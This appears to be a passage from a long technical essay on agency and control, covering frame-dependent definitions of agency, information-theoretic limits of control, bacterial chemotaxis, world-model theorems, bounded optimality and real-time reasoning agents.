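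Horibe and Suzuki's main example is the bacterium *E. coli*, which responds to a rise in temperature by suppressing the genes for respiration before the oxygen runs out. Its internal organisation makes warmth a signal that oxygen will run out. They call the difference between the anticipated state and the actual state the *internal gap*, and they hold that an agent uses this gap to correct itself. A second, *external gap* is the difference between how the system really works and an observer's model of it as pursuing some goal.

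Horibe and Suzuki sort systems by these conditions. A rolling stone has neither coarse-graining nor downward causation. A neural network that only compresses data has just coarse-graining, while the Watt governor, whose spinning arms close a steam valve when an engine runs too fast, has just downward causation. Large language models have both, but Horibe and Suzuki do not count them as agents, because people chose the objectives that shaped them. They credit the bacterium with minimal agency because its organisation serves its own maintenance.

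The verdict on the governor is hard to defend. The angle of its arms reflects the engine's speed and almost nothing else about the trillions of molecules in the steam driving the engine, which is a drastic compression. Horibe and Suzuki anticipate this objection and respond that the governor works by direct physical coupling, but the chemical reactions in a cell also work that way.

Their evidence about the bacterium also has a problem. In the experiment they cite, researchers reversed the relationship between temperature and oxygen, and the bacteria evolved a weaker anticipatory response. The lineage adapted over generations, which a single bacterium could not have done. A neural network would also change if its developers retrained it for new conditions. The remaining difference is that natural selection favours bacteria that survive, whereas developers choose whatever objective they like.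 That may be a good reason to distinguish organisms from machines, but it concerns where the loop came from. Two devices with the same parts and behaviour could receive different verdicts because of their histories.

Horibe and Suzuki wanted to separate a system's own organisation from an observer's interpretation of it, but they acknowledge that the available measures for detecting that organisation are themselves external evaluations.

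### Four choices in a reference frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any judgement about whether a system is an agent requires a *reference frame*, which consists of a boundary, a set of variables, and standards for what counts as a goal and what counts as adaptation. They start from the conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed and argue that each depends on one of these choices.

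The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or the surroundings, depending on the activity. Abel and colleagues credit a 2020 essay by Anna Harutyunyan with the point that both boundaries are plausible. Gupta (2024), in *The Agent-Environment Boundary*, adds that the line between actions and observations can move as an agent gains control over its environment and understands it better.

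*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) shows that where the boundary is drawn affects some central quantities in reinforcement learning. Suppose a light is red or blue with equal probability, and a program earns one point by pressing the button of the same colour. Before the program chooses, a processing step turns the camera picture grey. If this step is part of the agent, the environment supplies the colour, and the best policy earns 1 point per round. If the step is part of the environment, the agent receives only grey pictures, and the best policy earns half a point per round on average.

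A program that always presses the red button earns half a point under either boundary. Jiang's general result is that the expected return of a fixed policy does not depend on the boundary, though the optimal policy and its value do.

Where we draw the boundary can also change mathematical guarantees. In one of Jiang's examples, the only available action is worth 1 in one situation and 0 in the other, and a program that can't tell them apart predicts 0.5 for both. Its average return is 0.5 wherever we draw the boundary. If we treat the loss of information as part of the environment, the prediction is exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average return of 0.5. If we treat it as part of the agent, the prediction is wrong in both situations, and the theorem guarantees only −0.5.

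**The source of action.** Abel and colleagues support this claim with the causal test, which gives different results for different sets of variables. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a thermometer, its blueprint and the correctness of its readings. If the model contains all three, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. Leaving out the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, while leaving out the correctness instead makes the thermometer the goal.

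We can describe any system as pursuing a goal. We could say that a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20°C has the goal of doing so, and that a rock has the goal of convincing everybody that it is a rock. Abel and colleagues connect this with a known problem in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to work out a system's rewards from its behaviour. If every outcome has zero reward, all behaviour is equally good, so zero reward is consistent with anything a system does. To rule it out, we need a further principle, such as a preference for simple explanations.

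A policy that gives a different action for each input adapts in the sense that its output changes, but it is also a fixed rule that always gives the same action for the same input. Whether we call it adaptive depends on which changes in behaviour we count as adaptation.

### Does a frame make agency arbitrary?

Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. A train's speed also depends on a choice of reference frame, but once we choose the platform as our frame, the speed is a matter of fact, and a formula converts it into the speed that a passenger on another train would measure. Abel and colleagues don't yet have a formula of this kind, and they leave the mathematical definition of a frame and a proof of their main claim to later work.

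Abel and colleagues' four claims also differ in how strongly they count against the idea that agency is real. The choice of boundary mostly determines which system we are asking about. Weight also depends on whether we measure a person alone or with the stick they are holding, but this doesn't make weight arbitrary. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and base their argument on all four claims together.

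The thermometer example supports less than they need, because all three models contain a decision and a goal and differ only in where those appear. Kenton and colleagues deny that the models contradict each other, because "thermometer" stands for something different in each. In the online discussion, Everitt expected some agency to remain after a change to coarser variables, although the number of agents might change, but had no results to show this. If we leave both the mouse's position and the cheese out of the model, the test finds no decision. But this doesn't show that the mouse is not an agent, because the model lacks the variables that would reveal one.

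The claim about goals is the most serious, and the best reply is that some frames predict better than others. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest choosing a frame by its predictive or explanatory power. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we should treat a system as having beliefs and desires when doing so is useful.

A thermostat that sends a command every five minutes sends 288 a day. If we assume it has no goal, "on" and "off" are equally likely each time, which leaves 288 bits of uncertainty about the day's commands. If we instead assume its goal is to bring the room back whenever the temperature leaves the range from 64°F to 66°F, with as little switching as possible, we can predict every command from the temperature readings. Neither assumption contradicts the past commands, but only the second helps predict them.

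However, we can predict the same 288 commands from the thermostat's switching rule, without assuming a goal. To distinguish the two descriptions, we have to change the setup. With the air conditioner connected, we would wrongly predict from the goal that the thermostat will soon stop sending "on", and correctly predict from the switching rule that it won't. A person in the same position would soon stop, as we would predict from their goal, and nobody has a switching rule for people that works as well. So if we judge frames by how well they predict the results of such changes, we are back to the causal test.

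One objection is that the usefulness of goals depends on who is predicting. A being that could track every molecule in a person's body could predict what the person did next without mentioning goals. But it would still find that the person's movements change when the effects of those movements change, and that the thermostat's do not. Goals may be a convenience for observers with limited computing power, but the pattern that makes them useful doesn't depend on the observer.

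This also helps with the regress that Barandiaran and colleagues saw in letting an observer set an agent's boundary. A frame is a set of choices about how to describe a system, and those choices have the same consequences no matter who makes them, or whether anyone does.

Prediction won't always single out one frame, though. If someone relies on a notebook, we can treat it as part of the agent or as part of the environment she reads from. Both descriptions may predict her behaviour equally well, but the agent has much more memory under the first. Similarly, 7 bits per step cross a boundary drawn around a whole thermostat, but only 2.6 cross one drawn around its switch. A claim about an agent's memory or bandwidth is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the agent's boundary.

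## How much information, and what internal model, does control require?

One bit of information crossing an agent's boundary in each direction is enough for two-way influence. Control is more demanding, because it means keeping some quantity near a target while other things push it away. In 1956, the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby worked out an early general limit on control, which depends on how many different responses a controller has.

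### Enough responses for the disturbances

Suppose that an unheated room would stay at 35, 45, 55 or 65°F overnight, depending on the weather, and that a heater can add 0, 10, 20 or 30 degrees. Someone who knows the weather can keep the room at 65°F every night. If the heater can add only 0 or 20 degrees, they can keep the room at 65°F on two of the four kinds of night and at 55°F on the other two. No way of using these two settings gives fewer than two different temperatures across the four kinds of night.

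This is an instance of Ashby's *law of requisite variety*. In the form given in *Application of Cybernetics and Control Theory for a New Paradigm in Cybersecurity* (2013), the variety of the outcomes cannot be less than the variety of the disturbances divided by the variety of the controller's responses. Here that is 4 divided by 2. *Cybernetic Principles of Aging and Rejuvenation* (2014) has a fuller version in bits:

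H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(A) + H(A|D) − B.

E is the outcome, D is the disturbance and A is the controller's action. H(A|D) is the uncertainty about the action that remains once we know the disturbance. Someone who picks one of the four settings at random has H(A) = H(A|D) = 2 bits, so the two terms cancel and choosing among the settings doesn't help. B stands for buffering, such as thick walls that even out the differences between nights without anyone making a decision.

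*What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) points out that the law is a mathematical theorem, not a law of physics. Under the law, two disturbances count as one if the same response deals with both. The law gives only a necessary condition. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that responses must also come quickly enough, and that the law applies to the responses a system will make, not to all those it could make.

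### What a bit of observation is worth

Suppose you want to be sure that a cellar light is off, but you can't see it from the top of the stairs. If the switch has an "off" position, you can push it there without knowing whether the light was on. If the switch is a button that reverses the light, pressing it blindly doesn't help, because it will turn the light on if it was already off.

Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much difference observation can make:

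ΔH<sub>closed</sub> ≤ ΔH<sub>open</sub> + I(X;C).

The left side is how far a controller with feedback reduces the uncertainty about a system. ΔH<sub>open</sub> is the greatest reduction possible without feedback, and I(X;C) is the information the controller gathers about the system's state. With each bit it gathers, the controller can therefore remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what is possible without feedback.

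The button example illustrates the bound. If the light is equally likely to be on or off, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about its state, and pressing the button blindly removes none of it. An indicator lamp that is wrong one time in ten supplies 0.531 bits of information about the light. If you press the button whenever the lamp shows "on", the light ends up off nine times in ten. This leaves 0.469 bits of uncertainty, a reduction equal to the 0.531 bits the lamp supplied.

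Information can also fail to improve control. Suppose the light would be on only one night in ten if you did nothing. The same lamp now supplies 0.211 bits, but if you follow it, the light still ends up on one night in ten.

The open-loop term has to allow for every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose a parcel is equally likely to be in any of four bins. The red lever moves a parcel from bin 2 to bin 1 and otherwise does nothing. The blue lever moves a parcel from bin 3 or 4 to bin 1, but it also moves one from bin 1 to bin 3, or from bin 2 to bin 4. Pulling either lever blindly reduces the uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.5. But a controller that learns whether the parcel is in the first two bins or the last two can always get it into bin 1. With one bit of observation, it removes 2 bits of uncertainty, which is more than the sum of that bit and the 0.5 bits removed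 by pulling a lever blindly.

This is because the red lever removes a full bit when the parcel is known to be in bin 1 or 2, and observation can establish that. In *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004), Touchette and Lloyd therefore define the open-loop term as a maximum over all starting distributions. This makes the bound 1 + 1 = 2 bits, which the controller reaches exactly.

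### When errors grow by themselves

A light stays as you left it, but a broom balanced on a palm falls faster the further it tilts. A controller for a system like the broom needs a steady supply of information just to keep the system from moving further off balance.

For linear systems without noise, the *data-rate theorem* gives an exact threshold for how much information control requires. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) gives this threshold as the sum of the logarithms of the system's unstable eigenvalues, which are the factors greater than 1 by which errors grow at each step. The threshold is 1 bit per step for a system with one error that doubles each step, and 2 bits per step for a system with two independent errors that both double.

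Disturbances raise the requirement. Suppose an error doubles at each step, a disturbance then adds 1 unit of uncertainty, and the controller knows at first only that the error lies somewhere in an interval 10 units wide. With 2 bits it can learn which quarter of the interval contains the error, and move the middle of that quarter to zero. The remaining 2.5 units of uncertainty double to 5, and the disturbance brings them to 6. If the controller receives one of *M* possible signals at each step, an uncertainty of *w* becomes 2*w*/*M* + 1:

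| Signals per step | Start | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 21 | 43 | 87 | 175 | Grows exponentially |
| 2 (1 bit) | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | Grows by 1 each step |
| 3 (1.58 bits) | 10 | 7.7 | 6.1 | 5.1 | 4.4 | Settles at 3 |
| 4 (2 bits) | 10 | 6 | 4 | 3 | 2.5 | Settles at 2 |

With 1 bit per step, the controller can offset the doubling but not the disturbance, so the uncertainty grows without limit. With 2 bits, the uncertainty settles at 2 units. More bits soon make little difference. Even 10 bits per step would leave slightly more than 1 unit, because the latest disturbance always arrives after the latest observation.

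In *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018) proved that the minimum number of signals is the next whole number above the growth factor, which is 3 for an error that doubles and 2 for one that grows by half. Their result covers disturbances that are usually small but occasionally huge, which would cause a controller that always divided the same interval to fail.

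Their solution for growth factors below 2 uses a single bit per step. The bit usually indicates which side of the target the system is on, but at scheduled times it indicates whether the error is still inside the expected interval. If it isn't, the controller stops steering and searches larger and larger intervals until it finds the error again. Both kinds of message use the same two signals, so the controller needs memory to interpret the latest one.

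### The price of precision

Unlike a balanced broom, a house is stable. Left alone, it drifts towards the outdoor temperature and stays there, so the data-rate theorem gives a requirement of zero bits. But stability alone doesn't keep a house warm in winter. *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (Leighton, Betancourt and colleagues, 2026) gives a limit that also covers stable, noisy and nonlinear systems. If a controller has been holding a system in a steady range and suddenly stops, the system's entropy starts to rise. The initial rate of that rise is the least information per second that the controller needs to hold the system in that range.

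Suppose that a faulty light turns on or off at random, on average once a second. By their formula, keeping it off half of the time takes no information. Keeping it off 70% of the time takes at least 0.49 bits per second, 90% takes at least 2.5, and 99% takes at least 6.5. The required rate rises gradually with the target, with no threshold.

In this example, the controller that uses the least information sometimes turns the light on when it was off, even though its goal is to keep the light off 70% of the time. A controller that only ever turned the light off could also reach 70%, but its actions would depend more closely on the state of the light, so it would use more information.

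Leighton and colleagues measure the information flow from the system to the control action, which is close to what Abel and colleagues call plasticity. A control task therefore sets a minimum on how strongly an agent's observations must influence its actions. This minimum applies to holding a system steady, but not to moving it to a new state within a deadline. The required information can be zero if the aim is to spread a system out more widely than it would spread by itself.

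### A hundredth of a bit per second

The bacterium *E. coli* swims in straight runs of about a second, separated by tumbles that turn it in a random direction. It moves towards food by delaying the next tumble while the food concentration is rising. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2021), in *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*, measured how much information this takes.

They first derived the maximum speed at which such a swimmer could climb for a given information rate. This maximum rises with the square root of the rate, so a swimmer can make substantial progress with very little information. A hint that is right 56% of the time carries only about 0.01 bits, but someone who follows a thousand such hints will go the right way about 560 times and the wrong way about 440.

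To find the actual rate, they separately measured the quantities it depends on. They tracked swimming cells to measure the changes in concentration a cell meets as it moves. They held hundreds of other cells still and raised and lowered the concentration of an attractant around them by 10%, ten times each. Using fluorescent labels inside the cells, they measured how an enzyme near the start of the signalling pathway responded. They also recorded the enzyme at a constant concentration to measure how much it fluctuates by itself. Holding the cells still opened the loop, so their swimming could not affect what they sensed.

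The enzyme receives information at a rate of 0.22 bits per second times the square of the gradient's steepness, measured per millimetre. That is about 0.002 bits per second in the shallowest gradient tested and 0.035 in the steepest. A cell would need about 1 bit per second to tell on every run whether it was heading up the gradient. At 0.01 bits per second, it needs roughly a hundred runs to gather one bit. Yet the cells climbed at about 66% of the greatest speed that their information allowed.

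In 1977 Howard Berg and Edward Purcell argued that bacteria sense about as well as physics permits, given that food molecules reach a cell's receptors at random moments. Mattingly, Kamino and colleagues (2025), in *Chemotaxing E. coli do not count single molecules*, tested this by calculating how much information the arrivals carry about whether the concentration is rising. In shallow gradients, a typical cell captures at most about 1.4% of that information. The rest is lost to noise in the cell's own signalling. In the steepest gradient the share rises to about 10%, because even a poor sensor can follow a strong signal. Even the best 5% of cells are probably only about five times closer to the physical limit than a typical cell.

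The 66% and the 1.4% are compatible because *E. coli* makes good use of the information it has but has little of what is available. The square-root relation between information and speed limits how much this loss slows the cell. Endres (2026), in *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?*, notes that a simulated cell that used the arrivals perfectly climbed only a few times faster.

In *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits* (2026), Endres argues that a bacterium's swimming strategy protects it from noise. The bacterium never estimates which way to go, so errors just lengthen some runs and shorten others, and in shallow gradients they cancel out on average. A slime mould lacks this protection because it compares concentrations across its body and then picks a direction, so an error sends it the wrong way. But the argument assumes that the strength of the cell's response is fixed. A cell with a cleaner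 signal could respond more strongly, so noise can still limit the best achievable speed.

In a two-dimensional model, Leighton and colleagues found that a swimmer that can sense only whether conditions are improving does better by reversing than by tumbling. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* and the cholera bacterium swim by reversing.

### Does a good regulator need a model?

All these limits concern signals, but a controller may also need to know something about what it controls. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Their theorem is narrower than the title. As *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026) sets it out, a regulator is optimal if it minimizes the entropy of the outcome. The theorem assumes that the regulator knows the system's exact state and that everything is deterministic. Under these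 assumptions, the simplest optimal regulator is a *homomorphic image* of the system, which means roughly that its response is a function of the system's state. In the heated room, this means one setting for each kind of night.

*A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) repeats an objection that others had raised in blog posts, that the theorem applies to only some good regulators. If a heater has two buttons that both add 20 degrees, someone who alternates between them regulates the room perfectly, yet the night does not determine which button they press. Conant and Ashby excluded such regulators as unnecessarily complex. The "model" may also contain no information about the night, because if one setting suits every night, the simplest optimal regulator never changes its setting.

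Virgo and colleagues prove a different theorem, which does not require the regulator to know the system's exact state. They show that whenever an agent can perform a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them as observations come in. The theorem covers every good regulator only because the beliefs may be trivial and the model is part of the observer's description of the agent, so we can learn little from it about what is inside the agent.

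### A model of the disturbance

The *internal model principle*, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham proved for linear systems in the mid-1970s, is a more substantive result from engineering. An improvement to the simple cruise control that settled at 64.4 mph instead of 65 illustrates it. The better controller keeps gradually opening the throttle while the car is too slow and closing it while the car is too fast, so it stops adjusting only when the speed is exactly 65. It ends up holding the throttle at 6.5 degrees on the flat and 7 degrees on a 1% climb.

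Such a controller contains an *integrator*, a running total of past errors. When the error is zero, the total stays the same, so an integrator can produce a constant signal by itself. A steady climb is a constant disturbance, and the integrator reproduces it. On a road that rose and fell in a regular wave, the controller would need an oscillator of the same frequency. *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) stresses that the controller must model the source of the disturbances. An engineer may also use knowledge of the car to keep the loop stable, but the principle does not require the controller to contain a model of the car.

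The principle holds only if the error must go to zero for every disturbance of the given kind and some further condition is met, such as that regulation must survive small changes in the system. *Adaptation and Regulation with Signal Detection Implies Internal Model* shows why the further condition is needed, using a system whose output is zero whatever its input. This system regulates perfectly but contains no model. *A Bayesian Interpretation of the Internal Model Principle* (2025) finds one assumption in a later version of the theorem hard to motivate. The principle does not apply to a thermostat, which never brings its error to zero but lets the room temperature vary by a degree or so.

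### Many goals and long horizons

Richens and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, reached a stronger conclusion by considering agents that can pursue many goals. If such an agent performs close enough to optimally on a sufficiently varied set of multi-step goals, its policy contains an accurate predictive model of the environment. The result assumes that the agent sees the complete state of its environment, and that the next state depends only on the present state and the action. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) lists the other assumptions, which are that the number of states is finite, that any state can be reached from any other, and that the policy is deterministic.

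The proof extracts the model from the agent's choices. Suppose a lever works 70% of the time, and we let an agent choose between two goals: having the lever work more than *k* times in 100 pulls, or at most *k* times. A capable agent picks the first goal when *k* is small and switches to the second when *k* reaches about 70. We can therefore estimate the probability from the switching point, even if nothing inside the agent looks like a table of probabilities.

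With a single pull, the agent would only have to choose between "works" and "fails". It would make the same choice for a lever that works 51% of the time and one that works 99% of the time. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves more generally that agents with purely short-term goals don't need an accurate model, and that the accuracy they need grows with the number of steps in their goals. The paper also requires good performance only on average, rather than on every goal. The February 2026 extension of the original theorem covers randomized policies and environments that the agent can only partly observe.

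Here, "contain" means that an outsider could recover the information from the policy by setting different goals. The theorem does not imply that the agent has a separate model which it consults before acting. The recovery method also depends on being able to tell the agent what to pursue. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) considers agents that have to work out their situation from their own history, and these agents must hold the knowledge in memory.

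### Cheap loops and expensive tasks

A control loop needs few resources when errors do little harm. The temperature of a house with a thermostat changes slowly and stays bounded. The target range is a couple of degrees wide and doesn't change all winter. *E. coli* can swim the wrong way on almost half of its runs and still reach the food. Neither the thermostat nor the bacterium needs a model of its surroundings in any strong sense.

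Instability has the most abrupt effect on how much information control requires. A poor thermometer only makes a room less comfortable, but a controller balancing a broom will drop it if its data rate falls below the threshold. Greater precision raises the requirement gradually. An agent with a variety of distant goals also needs stored knowledge, and faster observations can't replace the memory to hold it.

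Stored knowledge can, however, replace some of the stream. If the controller in the doubling example could predict each disturbance, the disturbances would add no uncertainty. With 2 bits per step, the uncertainty would then shrink towards zero instead of settling at 2 units, and with 1 bit it would stay at 10 units instead of growing. The controller would still need at least 1 bit per step, because the doubling magnifies whatever it doesn't yet know about the error. If working out the prediction takes time, the error keeps doubling meanwhile.

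## Can an agent with limited time and memory keep pace with its environment?

In Hutter's model, the environment cannot send its next signal until the agent has acted, so AIXI could take a thousand years over each action without losing any reward. Even unlimited time would not be enough, however, because AIXI weighs every program that could have produced its history, and no procedure can determine in general which programs will ever produce an output. Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, called AIXI the optimal solution to the problem of artificial intelligence but noted that it is uncomputable. The approximations available at the time worked only in narrow domains or on toy problems.

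Hutter also designed a computable version, AIXI*tl*, which considers only programs of at most *l* bits and runs each for at most *t* steps per cycle. Each program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward that will follow. AIXI*tl* takes the action with the highest estimate, counting only programs that it has proved never to overestimate. Choosing each action takes on the order of *t* × 2<sup>*l*</sup> steps. A 100-bit program is about as long as a dozen typed characters, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ such programs, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If each ran for 1,000 steps on a machine that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, choosing a single action would take about 40 million years, compared with the five minutes available to the thermostat.

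### The best program for a given machine

In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian argued that artificial intelligence researchers had settled for the wrong standard. A perfectly rational agent takes the best action at every instant, which no real machine can do in a complex environment. Researchers had instead built programs that eventually return the action that would have been best when they started computing. A chess program of this kind finds the right move but may take 10⁵⁰ times too long.

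An agent could try to choose the best way to spend its thinking time, but making that choice also takes time, and it is often harder than the original problem. Russell and Subramanian therefore compare whole programs instead of single actions or single deliberations. In their model, a machine *M* runs a program *l* one time step at a time. At each step it takes in an observation, carries out a limited number of instructions, and sends out an action. If the program is still computing, it may send a null action or repeat its last one, and the environment moves on regardless. The value V(*l*, *M*, **E**) is the average utility of what then happens across a set of environments **E**. An agent has *bounded optimality* if it runs the program

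*l*<sub>opt</sub> = arg max<sub>*l* in L(*M*)</sub> V(*l*, *M*, **E**),

where L(*M*) is the set of programs that *M* can run. Some program always meets this standard, because the maximum covers only programs the machine can run. A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess. A program that finds a brilliant move after its clock has run out simply loses the game.

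Their main example is a machine that reads the postcode on each letter and must send the letter to a bin before the next one arrives. It has several reading procedures, each with a running time and a quality, which is the expected reward from acting on its answer. A program is a sequence of procedures, and the machine acts on the best answer it has completed when the deadline comes. In a small worked case, three procedures take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and have qualities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. The value of a program then depends on the kind of deadline:

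| Program | Deadline known to be at 6 seconds | No deadline, but each second costs 0.05 | Deadline equally likely at any time up to 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-second procedure | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 5-second procedure | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7-second procedure | 0 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| All three in order | 0.20 | 0 | 0.25 |

Russell and Subramanian prove that running a single procedure is best when the deadline is known or when delay reduces an answer's value at a fixed rate. When the deadline is uncertain, running several in sequence can do better. Suppose the deadline is equally likely to fall at any time in the first 10 seconds, and three procedures run in order. The two-second procedure provides the best available answer from second 2 to second 7, and the five-second procedure does so from second 7 to second 10. The third would finish at second 14, after the latest possible deadline.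 The expected quality is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as running the five-second procedure alone. If the two-second procedure had a quality of 0.3 instead of 0.2, running it before the five-second procedure would raise the expected quality to 0.30.

They also simulated a sorter that could choose among 40 neural networks, which took from 1 to 40 seconds to run, with letters arriving at random intervals. The best sequence of networks and the best single network both reached peak performance at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the sequence performed about 7% better on the same hardware, and its performance held steady when the arrival times became more irregular.

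A program can even prepare for a deadline that is not known in advance, if it runs on a faster machine. Suppose it runs with a limit of 1 second, then starts again with 2 seconds, then 4, then 8. If the deadline comes after the first second, the last completed run will have had more than a quarter of the elapsed time. On a machine four times as fast, the program can therefore match one that was given the deadline in advance.

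Under bounded optimality, the designer must find the best program. This is feasible for the mail sorter, whose programs are ordered lists of known procedures, but nobody can search every chess program that fits in 8 megabytes. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) suggests a looser test that judges a decision by the information, time and resources the agent had when making it. An evaluator can apply this test without knowing the best program, but must judge what was reasonable.

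### Three steps of thought

When errors grow on their own, an agent that responds late has more to correct. Suppose an error of 1 unit doubles at each step. A controller that takes three steps to compute an exact correction faces an error of 8 by the time the correction is ready. A controller that computes a rough correction in one step faces an error of 2 and removes 90% of it, leaving 0.2. If the error is the tilt of a balanced broom that can't be recovered beyond 5 units, the rough controller keeps the broom up and the exact one drops it.

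A slow controller also has to be more accurate. If it responds every three steps, the data-rate theorem's minimum of 1 bit per step becomes 3 bits per response, and each response has to remove more than seven eighths of the error instead of more than half.

Disturbances make delay harmful even for a perfect controller. If a new disturbance again adds 1 unit of uncertainty at each step, the disturbances that arrive during the three steps the controller spends computing grow to 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 units before it can respond to them. Over many cycles, the exact controller's range of possible errors settles at 7 units just after each correction and 63 just before the next, compared with 1.25 and 3.5 for the rough controller.

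### Acting while still computing

Large neural networks have made this problem more pressing because they tend to make better decisions than small ones but take longer to make them. In *Enabling Realtime Reinforcement Learning at Scale with Staggered Asynchronous Inference*, Riemer, Subbaraj and colleagues (2024) studied agents in environments that keep changing while the agent computes its next action. A Game Boy, for example, shows about 60 frames a second, so a network that needs half a second per decision acts on one frame in 30. On the other 29, the agent follows some default behaviour, such as pressing nothing.

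Riemer and colleagues measure *regret*, the reward an agent loses compared with the best policy acting at every frame. They prove that it has three parts. One comes from having to learn, one from inaction while the default is in charge, and one from delay, because each action responds to an old observation. In the worst case, the loss from delay for each decision is at least proportional to

1 − *p*<sup>*n*</sup>,

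where *n* is the number of steps a decision takes and *p* is the probability of the likeliest next state in the least predictable situation. For a 30-frame decision, this is 0.26 if *p* is 99% and 0.96 if *p* is 90%. In a fully predictable environment it is zero.

Running many copies of the network with staggered start times removes the inaction. With 30 copies, each starting one frame after the last, the agent acts on every frame, but each action still responds to a picture half a second old. Extra processors therefore let the agent act more often but don't shorten this delay. In the doubling example, three staggered copies of the exact controller would keep the error between 7 and 15 units instead of 7 and 63 if each allowed for the others' corrections, though the rough controller would still do better.

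In the experiments, networks with 1 million to 1 billion parameters learned to play simulated games running at normal speed. In Pokémon Blue, where the player sets the pace, staggered agents with 100 million parameters got through battles faster than agents that alternated between acting and learning. In Tetris, where pieces fall whether or not the player is ready, agents with a single copy of the network could not beat random play at 1 million parameters or more, whereas staggered agents earned far more reward even at the largest sizes. Consistent with the theory, large networks surpassed human scores in the fairly predictable Atari game Krull despite their delay, but struggled to keep up with people in Boxing, where the opponent is erratic.

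These results depend on having plenty of hardware. Each copy had its own processor core, and the number of copies needed grew in proportion to the time per decision. If the copies shared one chip, they would compete for memory and slow one another down.

Robots with large models must compute future actions while carrying out earlier ones, as *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (2025) argues. *SmoothRL* (2026) describes this as standard for general-purpose robot policies. The model usually produces a batch of actions at once. In an example from *JEPA-Tuner* (2026), a model predicts 12 actions from the observation at step 5, which takes four steps. The robot skips the first four actions because their time has passed, and carries out the other eight. The last action is based on an observation 11 steps old, so the robot runs open loop within each batch, like a striking snake.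 The same paper finds that existing methods of this kind perform much worse when the delay is long.

*Learning to Act While Waiting* (2026) adds a fast policy that steers the next batch of actions. The policy receives the actions the robot has already committed to and a new observation taken partway through the large model's computation. This is meant to reduce the delay itself, which staggering leaves in place.

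### Learning how long to think

A language model can choose how long to reason before it acts, so it could in principle think briefly when a car is approaching and at length when the road is clear. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye et al., 2025) tested this with three games that advance each time the model has produced a fixed number of *tokens*, the short pieces of text in which it writes. On a scale from 0 to 1, an agent that planned at length scored 0.92 with 32,000 tokens per step and 0.05 with 4,000. One plan drove a snake into a wall because the snake had moved while the model was thinking. An agent that always answered in time was unaffected by the time limit, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games became harder.

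Wen and colleagues then ran two models side by side. One planned continuously, and the other chose an action at every step after reading the first model's unfinished reasoning and the latest state of the game. The pair's score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 as time pressure rose, and from 0.88 to 0.50 as the games became harder.

Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a small model to manage its own time in the games Frogger and Snake. A model trained on games that waited for it lost at least 97% of its reward under the highest time pressure. Their own method lost 18% on the kinds of task used in training and 31% on a new kind when the time per step fell from 400 tokens to 50. They made three changes to the training, and the scores in Snake show what each one added:

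| Training | 200 tokens per step | 100 tokens per step | 50 tokens per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| The game waits for the model | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| The game runs on | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| New observations also arrive during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| The game also speeds up gradually in training | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The same model on the same hardware went from almost nothing to 0.85 at the fastest speed, so much of its failure to keep pace came from how it had been trained. The two-model design earned an average of only 18% of the available reward on new tasks in this test. This result is not quite comparable with the original one, because the model was smaller, the time limits were far tighter, and it had trained in games that waited for it to act. Schneider and colleagues also trained a model to act without reasoning. Time limits did not affect it, but it earned little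 reward, and the models that had learned to reason under time limits matched or beat it even at the fastest speeds.

### The cost of departing from a default

An agent that runs out of time falls back on some default. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, build a theory on this by charging the agent for every bit by which it departs from its default policy. Let Q(x) be the probability of choice x by default, P(x) its probability after deliberation, and U(x) its utility. The agent should choose P to maximize

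F = Σ P(x) U(x) − (1/α) Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)].

The first sum is the expected utility. The second is the information the choice requires, in bits, and 1/α is the utility subtracted for each bit. The best P(x) is proportional to Q(x) × 2<sup>αU(x)</sup>, so choices become more likely as their utility rises, and this effect is stronger when less utility is subtracted per bit.

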